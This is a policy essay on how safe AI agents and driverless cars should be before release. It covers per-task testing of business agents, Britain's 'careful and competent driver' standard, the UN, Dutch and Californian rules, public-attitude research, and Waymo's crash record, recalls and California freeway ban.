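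For refunds, the specification could allow the agent to pay only customers who have overpaid, only up to the amount they overpaid and only to the account the money came from. An ordinary program could check all three conditions before any money moves. The agent might still misunderstand a complaint, but it could not send a customer $50,000 by mistake. The ITU report mentions existing software that checks compliance with tax rules and building codes in a similar way.

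A specification for a helpful reply to a grieving customer is much harder to write. An agent could also follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm if the person who wrote them forgot something. And companies buy agents largely to avoid spelling out every step. The ITU report acknowledges that agents are valuable because of their autonomy, and it would let agents make low-risk decisions automatically while people continue to approve high-risk ones. So the contractor model works better for refunds and deletions, where a company can write down most of what must not happen, than for open-ended conversation.

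### The cost of many standards

Testing each task separately takes a lot of work. If an insurer checked 300 examples of each of its 40 tasks after every model update, and the model was updated four times a year, it would need 48,000 checks a year. At five minutes each, they would take 4,000 hours, which is more than two full-time employees could do. A large insurer could easily afford the extra salaries, but a firm of ten people could not.

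Companies could reduce the cost by grouping similar tasks or relying on the supplier's existing tests. But Reed and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose agents rarely consider the needs of particular industries, and that the companies adapting those agents don't know exactly how each customer will use them. A supplier's test may show that an agent can issue refunds in general, but not that it can apply one insurer's cancellation rules.

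Strict standards for risky tasks may also keep agents out of the tasks where people most want them. Mills found that one in five British adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them, and that demand was strongest for complex or high-stakes choices such as debt advice, pensions and investments. Many of these people have no adviser, so the case for a lower standard where no human is available conflicts with the case for a higher one where mistakes are serious. A staged release could ease the conflict by letting an agent explain pension options long before it is allowed to move anyone's savings.

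### Agents that cross from one task to another

A manager who tells an agent to "sort out this complaint" may not know which tasks that will involve. The agent might read a file, write to the customer, issue a refund and merge two duplicate records. If each task has its own standard, it is unclear which one applies to the whole job.

One answer is to set the standard action by action. An agent could handle a complaint freely but would need approval to delete anything. Reed and colleagues similarly argue that companies should use technical limits to keep an agent within its intended scope, and not rely only on a policy of reviewing its decisions afterwards. Those limits need to cover totals as well as single actions, since a hundred mistaken refunds of $100 cost as much as one of $10,000.

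Testing each action separately is still not enough. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. Shavit and colleagues describe a company that tested its technical support agent separately on gathering information, calculating and reasoning, but note that this doesn't show whether an agent can reliably put the steps together. Some mistakes also appear only when actions are combined. Changing a customer's address and posting a refund cheque are both ordinary actions, but if the new address is wrong, the cheque goes to a stranger. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend also testing the whole job in conditions as close as possible to real use.

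### Letting companies classify their own tasks

If risky tasks require more testing, companies have a reason to describe their tasks as safe. An insurer could say that its agent only "prepares" refusals because a clerk clicks a button to confirm each one, even if the clerk confirms hundreds an hour. The AI Act leaves some room for this. A provider that documents its reasons can decide that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task.

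Companies may also prefer not to investigate how much harm a task could do, for the same reason they may prefer not to monitor closely. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can later use against the company, whereas a company that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know about a problem.

A regulator could classify the tasks itself, but a fixed list has other problems. Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act for imposing rigid requirements that may not fit a particular use while missing risks nobody foresaw in 2024. For instance, the Act's list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not AI that decides claims, although a wrongly refused claim can harm a family more than a slightly high premium.

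Classifying tasks by measurable facts would leave less room for argument. A regulator could require stricter testing for any agent that can spend more than a certain amount, change more than a certain number of records or take an action the company cannot reverse within a day. An insurer could still argue about whether refusing a claim is "preparation", but would find it harder to dispute how many claims its agent had closed. Regulators could then audit a sample of the tasks companies had classified as low-risk and check how many customers had successfully appealed.

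## Which human is the benchmark? How driving law decided

Britain has spent eight years working out how well a driverless car should drive, and the standard is still a draft. The process is useful for judging other AI agents because the people in charge published their reasons, the options they rejected and the objections they received.

### Three possible standards

In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two bodies that advise on legal reform, to review the law on driverless vehicles. Their joint report of January 2022 describes three standards on which they had consulted, from strictest to least strict:

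1. As safe as someone who drives competently and carefully.
2. As safe as someone who never causes a "fault accident", meaning one for which the driver is to blame.
3. Overall, safer than the average human driver.

The average driver is a low standard because a few very bad drivers can pull the average down. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers cause 5 crashes per ten million miles and the other 10 cause 50. The average is 9.5. A driverless car that caused 8 would be safer than average but would crash 60% more often than nine out of ten drivers. BLM, a law firm, raised this problem in its reply to the consultation.

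None of the three standards won a majority among the 89 respondents. Twenty-four favoured "safer than average", 22 the competent and careful driver, and 5 the driver who has no at-fault accidents. The other 38 wanted a variation, a mixture or something else. But nobody argued that the economic or social benefits of driverless cars would justify more injuries.

Several companies that supported the average feared that a higher standard would keep the cars off the road. Five AI, a British developer, said too high a standard would be impossible to meet, and to prove, before release. Supporters of the competent and careful driver included insurers and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents. Kennedys, another law firm, predicted public anger if a driverless car injured somebody by driving in a way the law would not accept from a person. The few who chose the second option thought it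 would be easier to measure. But one respondent, cited in the Commissions' analysis of the replies, noted that a driver can cover many miles without facing a situation where a fault accident could happen, so a clean record may be weak evidence of skill.

Some respondents wanted a stricter standard than any of the three. Transport for London wanted cars safer than a competent and careful driver, and the Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75% fewer casualties than human drivers cause. Others questioned the choice of benchmark. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, proposed comparing driverless cars with a competent driver in a car with the best driver-assistance technology on sale. A driverless bus should arguably be as safe as other buses, which are much safer than cars.

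The Commissions added an argument about punishment. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people between 2009 and 2018 for causing death or serious injury by driving, but a driverless car has no driver to imprison. If driverless cars only had to match the average driver, a regulator might have to treat an occasional crash as bad as a drunk driver's as a normal consequence of the technology, as long as total crashes stayed low enough. This weakens the claim by Reed and colleagues that society already accepts human-level performance. Society tolerates the average driver's crash rate because it has not managed to lower it, and courts still imprison some of the drivers responsible.

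The Commissions concluded that how much risk the public will accept is a political question. Instead of choosing a standard themselves, they recommended that the transport secretary publish a measurable one before authorising any vehicle.

### What Parliament chose

In August 2022 the government proposed the competent and careful driver as the benchmark. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), officials judged 56% of the 66 replies they could classify to be supportive, 39% opposed and 5% neutral. Respondents were commenting on a single proposal, so its supporters did not necessarily prefer it to the Commissions' other two options. None of the opponents thought the standard was too strict. Some wanted a stricter one, and others had misread it as less strict than the government intended.

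A few respondents worried about a difference between criminal and civil law. One said the criminal law standard of careful and competent driving was "materially lower" than the safety civil law requires of consumer products. The department replied that product safety rules would still apply and that the driving standard was a minimum.

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the transport secretary to write safety principles and use them in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that driverless vehicles have a safety level "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without these vehicles.

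A fleet could achieve one aim and not the other. Suppose human drivers cause an average of 100 injuries per billion miles, and careful and competent ones cause 60. Driverless cars that caused 90 would make the roads safer but fall short of the careful and competent driver. Cars that caused 60 would match that driver, but if they drove two billion miles a year, half replacing ordinary driving and half replacing train journeys, they would cause 120 injuries where there had been 100. Injuries per mile would fall but total injuries on the roads would rise, and the Act's wording does not settle which measure counts.

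The second aim accounts for the realistic alternative, which a comparison with a good driver leaves out. Similarly, an insurer's AI agent could match its best clerks and still do harm if it led the company to close the office where customers got help with claims.

### Why the draft asks for equivalence and no more

The words "or higher than" allowed the government to set a standard above that of a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June, instead proposes equivalence as the minimum and gives three main reasons.

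The first is that nobody has defined a higher standard. When the department asked what driving better than a careful and competent person would look like, many answers described behaviour that others had listed for the careful and competent driver. Companies said they could not measure their cars against something so vague. The second is that the United Nations was about to adopt rules based on the careful and competent driver, so a stricter British standard could mean extra requirements for manufacturers. The third is that a stricter standard would probably delay the introduction of cars that might save lives. Kalra and Groves had made the same argument using their model for RAND.

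The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the department has no measurable definition of a careful and competent driver either. It rejected all numerical targets, including one that would have required cars to match the safest few per cent of human drivers. A higher standard could also be defined by behaviour, such as driving well enough to pass an advanced driving test. The argument about delay is stronger, but how strong depends on the length of the delay, which the department did not estimate. It did cite Waymo's crash record as a sign that the company's cars already do better than the average driver. If so, a somewhat higher standard might not delay Waymo much.

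That leaves international alignment as perhaps the most practical reason. A manufacturer that had to meet a special British standard might launch elsewhere first. This is a good reason for a medium-sized market to follow others, but it does not show that the international standard is right.

Critics had already objected to using a human benchmark. A second document of the same name, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 replies to a 2025 call for evidence. Several respondents pointed out that the public expects far more of trains and aircraft than of drivers, and thought driverless cars should be treated like trains and aircraft. Some suggested that officials check before release whether the developer had followed good engineering practice, and compare the cars with human drivers once there was enough data. The draft keeps the human benchmark but, as these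 critics suggested, leaves the statistical comparison until after release.

### Behaviour instead of crash counts

When a company applies for authorisation, the transport secretary will consider ten principles rather than require the company to show that its cars crash less often than people do. Most of the principles describe how a good driver behaves. The car should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. It should also interact safely with emergency services and with the people most at risk in a collision. Two principles are specific to machines. The car must drive itself only within the limits of its design, and its developers must take account of the territory where it will operate.

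The department objects to crash counts mainly because they come too late. Companies have no large driverless fleets in Britain, so for some years there will be too few miles driven to tell a good system from a mediocre one, and crash figures arrive after the decision they are supposed to inform. The figures for human drivers have problems too, because crash rates differ between kinds of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably.

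Driving examiners in Britain judge driving by watching it. The agency that runs driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval agency to adapt the examiners' assessment framework for driverless cars. The two agencies intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes.

The department believes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be about as safe as such drivers. This assumption is weaker for machines than for people, because a car that handles a thousand roundabouts well might still fail at one with unusual road markings. A behaviour test for an agent therefore needs many more situations than a test for a person, including odd ones no examiner would think to set for a learner.

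Crash figures become available once the cars are on the road. The Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how well the vehicles perform, including against the Act's two aims. If cars that passed the behaviour test crashed more often than careful and competent human drivers, the test would have missed something.

That comparison requires a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Under the tenth principle, human data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. Calculating their crash rate means excluding both the crashes that other drivers cause and the miles they drive, but nobody records how many miles people drive while drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers cause 40 of every 100 crashes. If they drive 10% of all miles, the remaining drivers crash at 67% of the average rate (60/90). If they drive 30%, the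 remaining drivers crash at 86% of the average rate (60/70). A fleet that crashed at 75% of the average rate would fail by the first estimate and pass by the second.

The sixth principle is that developers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. It addresses Patrick Lin's worry that making one group safer may make another less safe.

The draft differs from the Law Commissions' advice, which was to publish a measurable standard. ITS UK, a trade body for transport technology, supports the principles in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government appears not to have published its decision yet. Lightwood, the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for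 automated vehicles* (2026) that the final principles would come before it for approval in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the full system to be working in the second half of that year.

### The United Nations, the Netherlands and California

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a driverless system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must also use simulations, track tests and road trials to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring its cars after release. The British consultation adds that manufacturers must provide a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed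 argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It quotes the comparison with a careful driver as a "general concept", which suggests that in practice approval will depend mainly on the safety case and the tests.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a much more specific benchmark for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed. According to the Department for Transport, RDW would define a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors would then compare the system's driving with several sets of standards for human drivers.

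This largely answers the question of which human to use. The people who qualify for that programme are a real group, chosen by a procedure that predates driverless cars. Assessors could put twenty of them on the same road as the system and see how each handles a lorry that cuts in. The standard is also clearly above an ordinary driving licence, which casts doubt on the British claim that nobody can define anything higher. However, it measures how well people drive when they know someone is watching, not how often they crash over ten years. Driving under observation may be the right comparison for a machine that never gets tired or careless.

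Other employers could copy the idea. An insurer that doesn't know how often its careful and competent clerks make mistakes could test the clerks who are qualified to train or check their colleagues. It could give these clerks and the agent the same thousand claims, allow the clerks their ordinary working time, and use the clerks' error rate as the benchmark. The insurer would have to choose the group before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever clerks the agent happened to beat.

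In California, rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy commercially, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The announcement mentions no human benchmark among the criteria for a permit.

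Those miles can expose a very dangerous car, but they cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Mobileye, a developer of driving technology, gave the Law Commissions a rough estimate that an average driver has an accident once in 50,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour that is 1.5 million miles, thirty times the 50,000 miles of a Californian test phase. An average driver would therefore have about a 97% chance of completing the test phase without an accident, and a car that had accidents ten times as often would still have about a 72% chance.

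California therefore has to rely mainly on other evidence. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the manufacturer to describe a safety case that covers, among other things, its hardware, software, AI, cybersecurity and daily operations. The department may ask outside experts to review it. The manufacturer must also report hard braking and, depending on the type of system, system failures or vehicles that got stuck. These events happen far more often than crashes, so 50,000 miles can reveal more about them.

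| | Human benchmark | Main evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (draft) | Careful and competent driver | Behaviour in simulations, on tracks and on roads |
| United Nations | At least a competent and careful driver | Safety case, audited safety management, three kinds of test |
| Netherlands (under consideration, lane-keeping only) | Driver who could enter examiner training | Driving behaviour compared with human driving standards |
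| California | None among the announced permit criteria | Test miles, safety case, reports of crashes and other events |

A company could satisfy California's rules without defining a good driver. But someone in the state still has to decide whether the remaining risk in a safety case is acceptable, and without a stated benchmark the public cannot easily tell how strict that decision was. In Britain, a company knows which driver its car has to match, but not how many crashes that standard allows.

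### How safe do people want the cars to be?

The public may want more than any of these rules require. The research project Driverless Futures? told the Law Commissions that some early studies suggested a sizeable share of people want driverless cars to be at least a hundred times safer than conventional ones, about as safe as trains and aircraft. The Department for Transport cites a survey by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that raising the standard above the careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents.

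The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) examined what people think when they have time to consider the question. The consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, the small Scottish city of Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. They questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed how a good driver would handle various incidents. They also answered an online survey a few days before and after.

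The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 38% beforehand to 73% afterwards. The share who were not sure fell from 45% to 17%, and the share opposed fell from 17% to 11%. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to both people and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

The workshops had no comparison group, and the participants were not a representative sample. The organisers also showed them a chart that placed careful and competent driving well above the average, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood this. This suggests that many people who are unsure about "careful and competent" do not realise how demanding the government means it to be. Almost everyone who considered the average driver as a standard rejected it, so the results do not show that the public would accept parity with ordinary drivers.

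Participants may even have understood the standard as stricter than the government does. When they discussed a crash, they rarely excused the driver and usually said a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Some wanted cars that made no mistakes, though they admitted this might be impossible among human drivers. A non-driver in Norfolk objected to basing the standard on "what humans do" at all. A non-driver in Leicester disagreed, arguing that people do not ban everyone from driving after one accident and should allow machines some leniency too. If most people expect a careful and competent car never to be at fault, the first serious crash could damage trust even in a fleet that comfortably meets the legal standard.

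### Is the demand for more a bias?

One view is that regulators should try to correct the demand for much safer machines rather than give in to it. KPMG, the accounting firm, noted in its reply to the Law Commissions that most drivers believe they are safer than average. People who overrate their own driving will also overestimate how good a machine must be to improve on it. New risks seem worse than familiar ones, and workshop participants said they remember bad driving more vividly than routine driving. They also expected to want less proof once they were used to the cars, just as they trust aircraft without asking for data. If a stricter standard kept safer cars off the road to satisfy a fear that would soon fade, more people would die in crashes.

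But part of this demand is reasonable. In the earlier example, careful and competent drivers cause 60 injuries per billion miles and driverless cars cause 90. Total injuries would fall if everyone switched from ordinary driving, but the injury rate for careful drivers who switched would rise by 50%. These drivers are right to want more than a small improvement on the average. The careful and competent benchmark addresses their objection without requiring cars to be a hundred times safer than people.

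### Or a condition of consent?

The other view is that people have a right to set conditions on a risk that others impose on them. A pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi, unlike its passenger, has not chosen to take the risk. Transport for London told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured on the city's roads in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. The people most exposed to driverless cars may therefore be those who never ride in one. On this view, someone who understands the figures can still reasonably want a much safer machine, just as a patient can reasonably decline an operation with good odds.

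The comparison with a patient is limited because a patient who declines treatment bears the consequences, while a public that demands a safer car also decides for the people whom human drivers will hit in the meantime. Those people did not consent to the delay. Pedestrians also never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers, and keeping out a car that is safer than human drivers still leaves them exposed to risks that others impose.

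Consent may also depend more on who checks the crash rate than on the rate itself. In the workshop survey, 35 of the 84 people said independent certification or audits would be the information they trusted most to show that a driverless car was safe. Sixteen chose real crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Several groups said they distrusted manufacturers' claims. A government that wanted the public's agreement might therefore gain more from independent testing than from requiring a further 20% cut in the crash rate.

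### What would settle the choice

Better research could show how much of the demand comes from misunderstanding. A survey could randomly divide a large representative sample into three groups. The first would answer with no explanation. The second would first learn that the careful and competent driver is safer than average, and the third would also see an estimate of how many people would be killed or injured because a stricter standard delayed the cars. If the third group asked for little more than the careful and competent driver, regulators would have good reason to keep the standard and explain it better. If it still wanted cars ten times safer, it would be hard to call that demand a simple error. DG Cities and Reed Mobility also recommended a representative survey, mainly to test how to explain the benchmark.

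The survey should have separate questions about riding in a car and walking near one. People who accept a risk as passengers but reject the same risk as pedestrians are probably objecting to having no choice, which a better explanation would not fix. The survey should also be repeated with the same people after driverless taxis have operated in their city for a year, because a demand that disappears with experience is a weak reason for a permanent rule.

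Research cannot determine how many injuries a government should accept to respect a considered public preference, and the Commissions left that judgment to elected ministers. Ministers could avoid choosing a single permanent level by raising the standard over time. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested to the Commissions that cars start about 5% safer than the benchmark and improve by another 5% every other year, so that after ten years they would have to be more than a quarter safer. The Commissions saw some attraction in a rising standard. Ministers could let the first cars onto the road early and promise the public something better than parity later, but they would need a numerical measure of safety, which the draft principles do not include.

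## Does a better average excuse shared faults? Waymo's record

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, is owned by Google's parent Alphabet. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, enough to compare them with human drivers. Waymo says they had 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. But in November 2026 California barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

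Waymo and California could both be right. The crash-rate comparison covers driving on city streets, while California acted on a freeway fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix, so a national average would be a poor comparison.

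Federal rules require Waymo to report even minor collisions, whereas people often don't call the police. The police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, by a federal estimate. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to 3.77 per million miles. Its own rate is 0.67, or 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, so the comparison understates its advantage there if the police miss some of those too.

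Waymo's serious-crash rate of 0.01 per million miles is based on only about three crashes in 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 58 over that distance. Waymo could have been lucky, but even if its true rate would normally produce nine crashes, that would still be about 85% below the human rate. Some recent crashes may also be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police report. Three more would double its rate to about a tenth of the human one. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

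The benchmark is the average for all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo would also like a rate for sober, attentive drivers, but it can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Britain has the same problem with its standard of a "careful and competent" driver. This may not matter on city streets, because Waymo's rate is so far below the average. If attentive drivers had 0.07 serious crashes per million miles, a third of the average rate, Waymo's rate would still be a seventh of theirs.

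Waymo made these calculations itself, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat them, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead, over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This study is a useful check because it did not rely on police records, but it is not independent because Waymo was involved.

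### What the average leaves out

A crash rate omits dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. If a car drives past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing, the rate stays the same. A fleet could do this hundreds of times before the rate rose.

Waymo also combines the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few for reliable statistics. A fault in a new update therefore barely affects an average built up over several years. Waymo decides whether a new version is ready by using a safety case and testing each version before release, rather than by using the average.

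The comparison also doesn't cover freeways. Waymo first offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison with human drivers. California therefore cannot use the difference between 0.01 and 0.21 to judge whether the cars are safe on a freeway, let alone beside a road crew.

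Even on city streets, the advantage varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For rear-end injury crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused, so some of the 88 may be cases of people running into Waymo's cars.

### Driving past stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

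Waymo's software had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses. An update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo identified the fault in October and had updated every affected car by 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

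At least in public, Waymo did not treat a good average as an excuse when its cars passed stopped school buses. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, and went ahead anyway. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* quotes the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who pointed to its better record with pedestrians but added that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better".

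The update did not end the violations. Austin's school district had documented 19 by late November 2025 and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would do so. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district reported another violation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars.

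On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, but gave no total. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the original fault lasted about two months, whereas the later incidents could be spread over most of a year. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next ten, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 1.5. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

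At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle went past, and then the assistant wrongly answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

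Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles. The Waymo did rather well compared with them until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, but it failed by the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would have waited. A software update may not be a complete remedy, because if remote assistants misread camera images, Waymo has to fix their training, their screens or the way the car uses their answers.

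### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off and, by Waymo's account, suffered minor injuries. Waymo argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

Such an estimate depends on how fast the imagined human was driving. Suppose a child appears 20 feet ahead of a car travelling at 20 mph. If the car brakes hard after a quarter of a second, it hits the child at about 12 mph. An attentive person driving at the same speed who takes a second to react hits the child at 20 mph, before starting to brake. But a person with the same one-second reaction time who had already slowed to 10 mph because of the school would stop just in time.

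In this example, the car does better than a person driving at the same speed but worse than a more cautious driver. NHTSA is investigating the second comparison. Its question is whether the car, however fast it reacted, was cautious enough given the school, the time of day, the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles.

### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway fault appeared at least three times in 2026, and Waymo twice made changes and then resumed. The table draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

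| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated them and began to resume on 25 June |
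| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes | California banned driverless freeway driving, and Waymo paused it in every city and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo gave two possible reasons for the May incidents. Either the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Five of the six incidents in Phoenix happened on a single day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Errors cluster like this when many cars share one fault and meet the same unusual situation. The June update was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in them.

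On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, where construction was under way. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's ban on Waymo's autonomous cars on state freeways took effect on 11 November, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported, but the cars kept running on ordinary streets.

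In the recall that followed, Waymo kept driverless cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A separate recall, filed the same day, followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's hand signals at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

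### What California objected to

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may have objected because it thought the cars would probably hurt somebody, because it no longer trusted Waymo to fix the fault, or because it believed no vehicle should enter a closed lane, whatever the odds of a crash.

The law does not settle which standard applies. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), California's DMV may revoke a permit over an "unreasonable risk", which the rules leave undefined, or an "imminent hazard". Neither phrase refers to a human driver. The rules, adopted in April, also let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive, so it could bar Waymo from freeways without ending the whole service.

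In its public explanation, the department stresses repetition. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that he also said the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that had followed the 18 May incidents. A breach of the rules was evidently not enough by itself, because the cars had broken the same rule in May and were back on the freeways in June.

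A failed fix matters because it is evidence about whether the next one will work. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is good at fixing this kind of fault, so 90% of its fixes work, and a 20% chance that it is bad at it, so only 30% work. The chance that the company is good falls to about 36% after one failed fix and about 8% after two. Whether Waymo has had one failure or two depends on whether the April and May incidents count as the same fault. The cars missed closure signs in April and drove between cones in May.

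Failed fixes also weaken the argument that shared software is easy to repair. Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks in June, but every car that received an inadequate update was left with the same weakness.

### How dangerous were the closed-lane incidents?

The lack of collisions is limited evidence that the risk was low. If a car had a 1% chance of crashing each time it entered a closed lane, there would be a 79% chance of no crashes in 24 incidents. A 12% chance per incident would also be just consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Because several cars entered the same construction zone on the same day, the record provides less information than 24 independent incidents would.

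Whether freeway driving does more good than harm could depend on the unknown chance that one of these incidents causes a serious crash. Suppose human drivers have 0.05 serious crashes per million freeway miles and Waymo's cars have 0.01, not counting any in closed lanes. If the cars drive 20 million freeway miles a year, they prevent 0.8 serious crashes. The eleven incidents in 40 days that autumn amount to about 100 a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of causing a serious crash, they would cause 0.1 a year, and freeway driving would still do more good than harm. At 1%, they would cause one a year, and it would do more harm than good. All the figures except the incident rate are invented, but they show that 24 harmless incidents are too few to establish whether the fault is acceptable.

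California may therefore have been right to call the cars a hazard, even though it could not say how large the hazard was. Calling the hazard "imminent" is harder to defend on expected harm alone, because nothing in the city-street record suggests that these cars crash often.

### Could a human-equivalent standard justify the ban?

A standard that compares only overall averages could not. If each of the 24 incidents really had carried a 12% chance of a serious crash, the expected total would be about three crashes, compared with the roughly 55 that Waymo's cars avoided on city streets. If California had to choose between keeping the whole service and ending it, those figures would be a strong reason to keep it.

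California did not face that choice, because the 55 crashes avoided were on city streets, where the cars could keep driving after the freeways were closed to them. A good average can excuse a fault only if the fault cannot be removed without losing what makes the average good. Similarly, an insurer whose agent handled car claims very well and flood claims badly could send the flood claims back to its clerks and keep the agent for the rest.

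The risk is also spread unevenly. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers in the city benefit from Waymo's low crash rate, while road crews face the danger when a car enters a closed lane. Britain's draft principles address this unevenness, which an overall crash rate does not show.

A human-equivalent standard applied only to freeways might support the ban, but nobody can tell yet because Waymo has not published a comparison with human drivers on freeways. If Waymo must prove parity before its cars may use freeways, it has not met that requirement. But the same requirement would have kept the cars off freeways from the start, and California allowed them on before anyone had the data.

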